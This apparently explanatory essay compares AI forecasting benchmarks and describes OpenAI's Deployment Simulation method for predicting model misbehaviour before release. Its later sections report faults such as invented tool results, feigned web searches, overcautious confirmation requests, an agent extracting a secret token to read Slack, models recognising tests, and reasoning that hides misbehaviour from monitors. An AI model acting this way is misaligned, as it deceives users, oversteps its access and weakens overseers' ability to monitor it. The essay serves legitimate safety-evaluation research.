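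Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the plans, and GPT-6 Astra checked them for duplicates, unclear wording and inconsistent units. Neither model saw the finished papers at this stage. One question was how much a group of treatments in a pricing experiment would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something.

Vivalt then extracted the results from the finished papers and matched them to the questions. To compare effects on different outcomes, Vivalt divided each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome, a measure of how much the outcome varies between people. If 20% of visitors in the control group buy something, the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. A treatment that raises the share of visitors who buy by 2 percentage points has an effect of 0.05 standard deviations (SD).

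Only about one question in ten survived this process:

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Find registered studies that might have new results | 100 records |
| Keep those with 2026 results and detailed enough plans | 39 papers |
| Write questions from the plans | 14,103 questions |
| Match them to reported results | 5,307 |
| Convert the results to standard deviations | 3,171 |
| Remove numbers that aren't treatment effects | 3,068 |
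| Remove poor matches | 1,519 |
| Remove a complicated type of interaction effect | 1,459 questions from 36 papers |

Most of the discarded questions were dropped at the matching step, because a plan can generate many questions that the paper never answers with a single number. About half of the questions that did have a usable result were also poor matches. A paper might report a different subgroup or measure the outcome at a different time. Reviewers decided which matches to keep without seeing the forecasts, so they could not favour questions that a model had got right.

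This kind of reuse avoids the high cost of running 36 studies, but researchers still have to build the test. Language models make that much easier, since writing 14,103 questions by hand to keep 1,459 would hardly be worthwhile.

The test includes only studies with detailed plans and usable reported outcomes, and these studies may be easier to predict than others. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer, although this varied between models and sources. A low error may therefore partly reflect how well the researchers described their study.

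### How accurate the forecasts were

The models answered without web search or other tools, giving an average forecast and a range for each effect. Vivalt measured accuracy by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between forecast and result. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

GPT-6 Astra has a training cutoff of 30 April 2026, so Vivalt tested it only on results released from May onwards, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. The table compares all six models on those questions. The middle column weights papers equally, as in Vivalt's main analysis, and the right-hand column weights questions equally.

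| Forecaster | Papers weighted equally | Questions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0177 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0180 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0176 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0166 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0244 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0254 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.0400 | 0.0255 |

With papers weighted equally, Astra's squared error was 47% lower than from always predicting zero and 39% lower than from using the average of the other papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the result. Astra clearly has some ability to predict which treatments work and by how much, but without a human baseline, this doesn't show that it beats experts.

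Astra also seems to exaggerate effects much less than GPT-4 did. When its forecast was 0.10 SD higher, the reported effect was about 0.086 SD higher on average (a slope of 0.86). But the two tests used different experiments and methods, so newer models may not explain all of the improvement.

Part of the remaining error is sampling error in the answer key, as with survey answers. On average,

$$(\text{forecast} - \text{reported effect})^2 = (\text{forecast} - \text{true effect})^2 + SE^2$$

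where *SE* is the standard error of the reported effect. Vivalt subtracted the last term for the 538 questions where it was available. Astra's error on those questions fell from 0.0236 to 0.0145, which means sampling noise accounted for almost 40% of the original figure. No forecaster could have avoided that part.

Analysts' choices add further uncertainty. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, report that estimates by people who reanalysed 82 studies were within 0.05 SD of the published effect in only 28% of them. The problem is probably smaller for Vivalt's studies, because a registered plan limits the choices researchers can make after seeing the data. Still, improvements of a few hundredths of an SD may mean little if competent analysts often differ by more than that.

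### Why the test ranks recent models poorly

GPT-5.1 is clearly worse than the other five models, which are too close to rank. Claude Fable 5 moves from fifth place to second when each question, rather than each paper, has equal weight. On the larger set of papers released since February, the errors of Fable 5, the two Opus models and GPT-5.5 ranged only from 0.0323 to 0.0332. When Vivalt gave Fable 5 the same request again, its error fell from 0.0323 to 0.0296, a drop three times as large as the difference between the best and worst of those four models.

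The number of questions makes the test look more precise than it is. The 862 questions come from only 21 papers, about 41 from each, and a model that misunderstands one experiment will probably get many of its questions wrong. If *m* questions come from each paper and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the 862 questions would be worth about 96. A few badly predicted papers also account for much of the error. When Vivalt left out one paper at a time, Astra's error varied between 0.018 and 0.022.

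Comparisons between different periods are even less reliable. GPT-5.5 had an error of 0.0323 on all papers since January but 0.0233 on those since May, because the later effects were easier to predict. Comparing Astra's 0.0213 with GPT-5.5's 0.0323 would suggest an improvement of about a third, but the difference on the same questions is only 9%. Running the older models on each new set of papers avoids this mistake, and it takes fairly little compute here because the models only read a plan and answer questions.

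Vivalt also checked whether the models' stated uncertainty was accurate. Each model gave a range that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it 75% to 83% of the time. GPT-5.1's range contained it only 65% of the time, so the model was overconfident.

Coverage alone can be misleading, because a model could reach 80% by giving the same wide range for every question. Vivalt therefore sorted the questions by the width of the range and found that wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the width gave some indication of which results were hard to predict. Researchers could use this to concentrate on experiments where the forecast is uncertain and the answer would affect a decision.

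### Checking whether a model already knew the result

A paper's findings can become known long before its release, because economists present results at seminars, mention them on their websites and talk to journalists. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and removed the whole paper if any of its results had appeared too early.

The models also had to report whether they recalled any of the results. They reported recalling none from the 39 papers, though they did recognise some from papers that the search had already excluded. This makes the check more convincing, because it shows that the check can detect at least some leaks. But a model may be influenced by a result without recognising it, so how far a negative answer can be trusted depends on how many known leaks the check catches.

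If a model had memorised a paper, its errors on that paper should be close to zero. Vivalt therefore also removed each model's most accurately predicted papers one by one, up to half the sample. The remaining forecasts still beat the average of the other papers, so a few memorised papers can't explain the result. Partial knowledge would be harder to detect this way. A model that had read "the programme raised school attendance" in a conference abstract would know the direction of the effect but could still be wrong about its size.

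A result can also leak through the question, because researchers can revise a registered plan after seeing some data, and some plans report a small pilot study with similar results. Vivalt checked the plans and found no main results in them, and removing papers whose plans reported pilot findings made little difference. These checks make substantial leakage unlikely but can't rule it out.

### Forecasting contests and the Brier score

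Forecasting contests remove most of this doubt by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Elections, economic statistics and court decisions provide the answer key at no cost to the tester. The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

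The score rewards honesty. If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The last term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. When the true probability is 70%, even a perfect forecaster gets 0.21 on average, but when it is 95%, the figure is below 0.05. A contest full of near-certain events therefore produces good scores for everyone, and testers shouldn't compare raw Brier scores from different sets of questions.

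Small differences in skill also take a long time to show up. Suppose the true probability is 70%, one forecaster always answers 70% and another always answers 65%. Their expected scores differ by 0.0025, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.046. The better forecaster would need around 1,300 independent questions to be ahead by twice the standard error.

### ForecastBench

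ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. "Market" questions come from sites where people bet on events or publish forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the scoring, reports that each round has 250 questions of each kind. Epoch AI notes that the system collects new questions and outcomes every night.

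The human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best model tested, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement because many concern unusual, one-off events.

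The *p*-value for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, so the data don't show which is better or establish that they are equal. The institute acknowledges this and warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from those results. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

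Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. The test compares an AI system with people who were probably performing below their best.

Good Judgment also raises a more basic problem. Forecasters see the market's own estimate in the question, so a model could do well on market questions just by repeating the price. A price of 36 cents on a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens implies a probability of about 36%. An earlier analysis had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown.

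Dominus worked out what copying would score. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question, which adjusts for difficulty. If *d* is the average difference and *C* is the market's average Brier score over all questions, the published score is

$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{d + C}\right)$$

In August 2026, *C* was 0.0769. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 lower than the market's on the same questions, which gives them a score of 75.6. Cassi's system scored 76.6. A model that copied the market price given in the question would score 70.9, slightly less than if it matched the market exactly, because the given price is ten days older than the one used for scoring.

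The institute also ran its own baseline models with and without the market price. Without it, their median score on market questions was 51.5, barely above the 50 that comes from always answering 50%. With it, they reached 68.1, still worse than just copying the price. These baselines were simpler than the leading systems, but the result shows how much of a good score can come from the price.

Of 527 entries with enough finished questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did convincingly better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This comparison is a little harsh because it uses a newer price than the one in the question. Still, it changes what parity between models and superforecasters means on market questions. Both had a market price, which was already a good forecast, so the contest mainly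 measured whether they could improve on it.

Showing a model the market price is a reasonable test for someone deciding whether to use an AI system alongside a prediction market. Testers who want to measure the model's own judgement should also run the test without the price and compare the results.

### FutureEval

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) instead uses a new human baseline each season. The forecasting site runs tournaments of about four months, plus a two-week version called MiniBench. AI systems, known as bots, compete with one another on all the questions and with a team of ten professional forecasters on some of them.

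*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring tournament, in which 173 bots answered up to 297 scored questions. The professionals answered 99 of them and had three days for each. The bots had to respond during the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots for the team using only the questions that the professionals didn't answer. Otherwise, bots that had been lucky on the shared questions would have been more likely to make the team, and the team would have looked better than it was.

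The score for a yes-or-no question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. Because both teams answer the same questions, easy questions don't help either side. The table's last column restates each average as a typical case.

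| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability where professionals gave 80% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals' lead of 0.26 points had a *p*-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The tournament therefore couldn't detect a modest advantage for either team, and the small change since spring could easily be due to chance. The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large for chance to explain. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot individually.

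FutureEval is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench, because the people and the bots answered the same questions at nearly the same time. But most bots combine a language model with search tools and their own software, so a high rank doesn't show which model is best. To compare models, Metaculus also ran 65 bots with the same prompt, most of them differing only in the model. GPT-5.1 with extra reasoning came first in spring with 11.3 points, but its margin of error was about 4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 2.4 points behind. This contest also separates strong models from weak ones much better than it ranks the strongest.

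Adding more bots to a team does not necessarily improve its forecasts. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26. Averaging forecasts helps most when the forecasters are good and make different mistakes.

### Waiting for answers, and testing on the past

Even short contests take a long time by the standards of AI development. The spring tournament began on 7 January 2026, and Wilson published the main analysis on 2 September. By METR's estimate, the length of task models can complete doubles more than twice in that time. ForecastBench adds a new system to its main ranking only after 50 days, and its preliminary results after about ten days cover only dataset questions. Testers can get answers sooner by asking about next week, but a good forecast of next week's oil price may be weak evidence that a model can predict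 a new law's effects over two years.

Correlated questions are a problem here too. A war may decide twenty questions about oil, shipping, exchange rates and elections at once, and a forecaster who happened to expect it will score well on all of them. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason.

Testers can avoid the wait by asking a model about events that happened after its training cutoff. The *Financial Times* did this with US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the AI system did about as well as the market but no better, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market forecasts.

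Tests on past events can leak answers in ways that a live contest can't. A model with web access can look up the answer, and date filters may let through an old page that someone has since updated. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Someone writing in 2026 about early 2023 might ask whether Silicon Valley Bank would collapse, and a model could guess that it did because few people would have thought to ask beforehand.

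Vivalt's study is a test on the past in this sense, since the papers were already public when the models made their forecasts. It deals with both problems fairly well, because the models had no web access and the questions came from plans written for other reasons. But its results still depend on the stated training cutoffs being accurate and on the search having caught any early disclosures. Testers could avoid this by recording a forecast on the day a study is registered. The score would be very reliable, but the study can take years to finish, and by then the model would no longer be in use.

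## Replaying real users' conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI forecasts an unreleased model's behavior by replaying real ChatGPT conversations with it. OpenAI announced this method, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. A developer can check such forecasts against real use within weeks of the release, whereas forecasts of experiments can take years to check. The method works best when the old conversations resemble those the new model will face.

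### From an old conversation to a forecast

OpenAI starts by picking user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, it keeps only the conversation up to and including that message, so the kept text may be a single question or a long exchange.

The new model then writes one reply to each prefix in software that imitates the real product. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but this didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

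Next, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list of known faults and finalises the instructions graders will use for each.

The grader, GPT-5 Thinking in this study, labels every reply for each of the 20 faults on the list. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast rate is 20 per 100,000.

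After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates. Using the same graders makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal their mistakes, because a grader that mislabels harmless replies will do so both times. For example, OpenAI traced a low score for GPT-5.5 on a separate test of hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, a use its policies allow.

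In one test, Williams and colleagues ran the audit for new faults on a simulated release of GPT-5.1. They found that it would have caught in advance a habit OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They already knew about the habit, and it was fairly common, so this is only weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer fault.

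Users' reactions can also reveal unknown faults. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became obvious only when the user complained. A replay stops at the new model's reply, so it includes no such complaint. Users' reactions can therefore reveal faults to add to the list after a release, but not how people would respond to a model they haven't used.

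### How the forecasts turned out

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GPT-5.4 was the main test because the team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

Williams and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives. One was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test consisting of real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that each fault would be as common as with the previous model.

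For faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Extremist content accounts for much of this gap. No model produced any on Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change after all three releases, and the team counted each as a miss. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Missing a fault completely is a real weakness in a test, but the 12-to-7 result is weak evidence about the other categories. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

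Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
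| Stating facts it indicated were untrue in its reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted that the fault would triple, and its estimate of the new rate was almost exactly right. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. Its estimate was 21 times too low, and it predicted that the problem would nearly disappear when in fact it tripled.

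The team measures such errors by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller, so a forecast of double the real rate and a forecast of half the real rate both have an error of 2. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across the three releases. Forecasts and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some faults are always much more common than others, so last month's rates would probably correlate well too, which makes this figure less impressive.

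The planned comparison with last month's rates used a different score:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big(K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big)$$

where *N* is the number of real replies checked, *K* the number with the fault, and *p* the forecast rate. Lower is better. Deployment Simulation scored better than assuming no change on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, so the study provides no evidence of an overall gain.

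This result depends heavily on two faults, because Deployment Simulation's large gain on tool results almost exactly cancelled its large loss on untrue facts. It would have been ahead overall if untrue facts had been left out, and much further behind if tool results had been. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its grader for untrue facts is less precise than the others, so Deployment Simulation could have come out either ahead or behind.

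Deployment Simulation did better than the no-change assumption on 8 of the 11 faults that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine that changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which faults will change by that much, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that the no-change assumption is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on every one.

The method is meant to work before a model's release, but the main results come from blind forecasts registered after GPT-5.4 came out. The team had publicly registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts had *p*-values of 0.64 against the no-change assumption and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts. The final *p*-value against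 Challenging Prompts was 0.047, but the team had corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes and doesn't treat the result as confirmation.

Another correction weakened the case for the method. Someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. The *p*-value for that comparison was 0.20 before the team fixed its mistakes.

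### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If *A* is the fault rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, *B* the rate when it answers its own, and *R* the real rate, then

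$$\frac{A}{R} = \frac{A}{B} \times \frac{B}{R}$$

The ratio *A*/*B* isolates the effect of using old conversations, since the model and software are the same in both. The ratio *B*/*R* isolates the effect of the software, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same. If old conversations double the rate and the software halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by accident.

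Most of the large errors came from the software. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking, the software alone must have made the rate at least eight times too low (21 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 8). The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from the real product's, which it has since corrected.

The comparison also gives some support to simulating only one reply. Only GPT-5.4's own conversations include users' reactions to its earlier replies. If those reactions mattered a great deal, the results from the two sets of conversations should have differed more. The reactions could matter more after a bigger change, such as a new tool that leads people to use ChatGPT for other things.

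Using more recent conversations might reduce the remaining error, because the rate of the typical fault varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. But OpenAI also changed its models' system prompts during those weeks, so users' behaviour may not explain all of the variation.

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, shows the method in regular use. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what developers or users intend). To forecast the effect of switching to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the two models with each other rather than with real traffic. If simulation halves the rate for both models, the ratio between them is still right. OpenAI predicted, for example, that disallowed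 sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

According to the same report, OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release because it had changed the software too much. This check makes the forecasts accountable, but it was missing for the next model after the study. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old software and graders until the check is complete.

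### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some tests of misaligned behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a large training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one.

Replays should look less like tests because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.2's own conversations and measuring evaluation awareness in three ways:

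| Measure | Real traffic | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the conversation as an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how others grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read each finished conversation. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

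These results are strong evidence that replays look much more natural than conventional tests, but they don't prove that a model can't recognise a replay. The detector had to identify evaluations in general, and nobody had shown it what replays look like. A model that knew about the method might look for more specific clues, such as a user mentioning last month's news as if it had just happened.

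A model may also be able to recognise a test without thinking about it while answering. The detector classified every SWE-bench task as an evaluation, but the model's reasoning on those tasks never mentioned a test of its alignment. The detector's near-perfect record on conventional tests therefore doesn't mean the model behaved differently on all of them.

### Replaying tasks that use tools

An agent working on a program may use tools hundreds of times, and each result can depend on files, websites and services that have since changed. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could delete real data or leak secrets, which is the kind of behaviour the test is meant to detect.

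OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees. The simulator had access to what happened in the original task, so it could return the same result if the new model repeated a command. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

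A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested the realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of each task and trying to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The judge could evidently spot a poor simulation, so the 49.5% wasn't simply due to a bad judge. In later tests on simulated runs by newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge picked the simulated one about 42% of the time, so some detectable differences remained.

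The method has had one success with agents. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases similar in size to those predicted when it monitored its employees' use of the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison on 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a fall of 53%. "Serious" here means actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

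The fall is too large to be due to chance, but Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last comparison isn't exact, because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. Still, replays of agent tasks seem to be easier to recognise than replays of chats. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, though it can't account for awareness that didn't appear in the model's reasoning.

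The monitor's reliance on the model's written reasoning to judge misbehaviour may matter more. The same report found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that was harder for the monitor to detect.

### Faults too rare to find

Even a perfect simulation can miss a fault that seldom occurs. If a fault appears in a share *p* of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent replies is

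$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If 0.003% of replies have a fault, 100,000 replies will contain three cases on average. The chance of seeing none is *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 95%. For a fault that occurs in a fraction *p* of replies, it takes about 3/*p* replies to have the same chance of seeing it.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 replies | Chance in 1 million | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
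|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% of replies | 95% | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 39% | 99% | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 30 million |

OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at its current scale, to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A widely used chatbot can still produce such faults often. A fault that occurs once in 10 million replies would appear about 100 times in a billion.

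Seeing a fault once is also much easier than measuring its rate. If the expected number of cases is three, the actual number could easily be one or six, and the estimated rate would vary with it. When Williams and colleagues claimed that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind of misaligned behaviour, they therefore assumed that the audit would detect a fault only if it appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a fault with a rate of 0.00286% should appear about 20 times, and the chance of fewer than ten cases is 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten unknown faults raises the total risk of missing one to 5%. The calculation doesn't cover the possibility that a fault appears ten times and the audit still misses it.

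Grader errors are a bigger problem for rare faults than for common ones. Suppose a fault occurs three times in 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all three but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. That adds about ten false alarms, so only three of the 13 flags are correct. People can check 13 flags by hand, but a fault rate calculated from the unchecked flags would be more than four times the true rate.

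Testers can find rare faults with fewer replays by favoring conversations that seem risky. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million replies, and a filter selects 1% of conversations that contain half of the cases. Within that 1%, the fault occurs once in 200,000 replies, so testers need 600,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it, instead of 30 million. To estimate the fault's overall rate, they must then correct for the selection. OpenAI's LASER system uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out conversations that are especially useful for safety testing. But a filter works best when testers have some idea what they are looking for, and an unexpected fault may occur in conversations that look harmless.

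### A public version

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic.

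In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three GPT-5 models, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have less of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, but too inaccurate to decide most close comparisons. Individual errors could also be large. In Sheahan and Carroll's broader set of models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

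WildChat did much worse on six faults involving agents and tools, such as falsely promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors on these faults at about 37 times those on the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six, but a few extreme misses or a different way of averaging probably explains the discrepancy. Larger errors on these faults still make sense, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

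Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because developers usually keep their models' full reasoning private. For misaligned behaviour, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised Williams and colleagues' average error from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect depended on the fault. In Sheahan and Carroll's tests, hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

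Anyone can replay public conversations with models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to classify whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

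One explanation for the agreement between the two rankings is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency to behave well or badly that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations. In that case, inexpensive replays could give early warning of dangerous behaviour. The other is that common, less serious faults, such as stating false information or following instructions poorly, determine much of Petri's overall score. The agreement would then mean that both methods measure general quality, and neither ranking would be much evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

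The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. Many WildChat conversations are short and mundane, so they offer few opportunities for sabotage or resistance to oversight. Both methods also showed a similar trend over time, so the models' release order could explain part of the agreement. A better test would compare replays with Petri's scores for individual serious faults, using models released at about the same time.

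Another weakness is that an OpenAI model judges OpenAI's own models. Using o3 as the judge instead reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is also from OpenAI and may share the first judge's preferences. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that Petri's ranking may be fairer to competitors.

### Consent, privacy and outside checks

Reused conversations can contain private details, such as those about medical problems or family disputes. For its ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and employees' chats, automatically removed identifying information, and published only overall rates.

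That permission is much more general than the one WildChat's users gave. They explicitly agreed to let researchers collect and publish their conversations in return for free access. But a published chat carries a greater risk than one kept inside a company, because anyone can search it. Removing names may not be enough to hide a user's identity if they mention a rare illness and a small town. Users also write about relatives and colleagues, who had no chance to agree or refuse under either arrangement.

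Protecting privacy also makes the sample less representative. People who refuse to share their data may discuss more sensitive subjects, so the forecasts could miss faults that appear mainly in those conversations. This bias is probably stronger in WildChat, since its users knew that their chats would become public. OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts also don't cover conversations with attached files, which it left out for technical reasons, or traffic from other companies' apps.

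OpenAI produced the forecasts, the graders, the private data and the results of this study. Outsiders can read the registered forecasts to confirm that the team didn't change them, but they can't recount the faults in the real conversations. The team reported the 21-fold miss and the lack of an overall gain, which makes its account more believable. But an outsider would have had little chance of finding the copying error in the GPT-5.2 figures.

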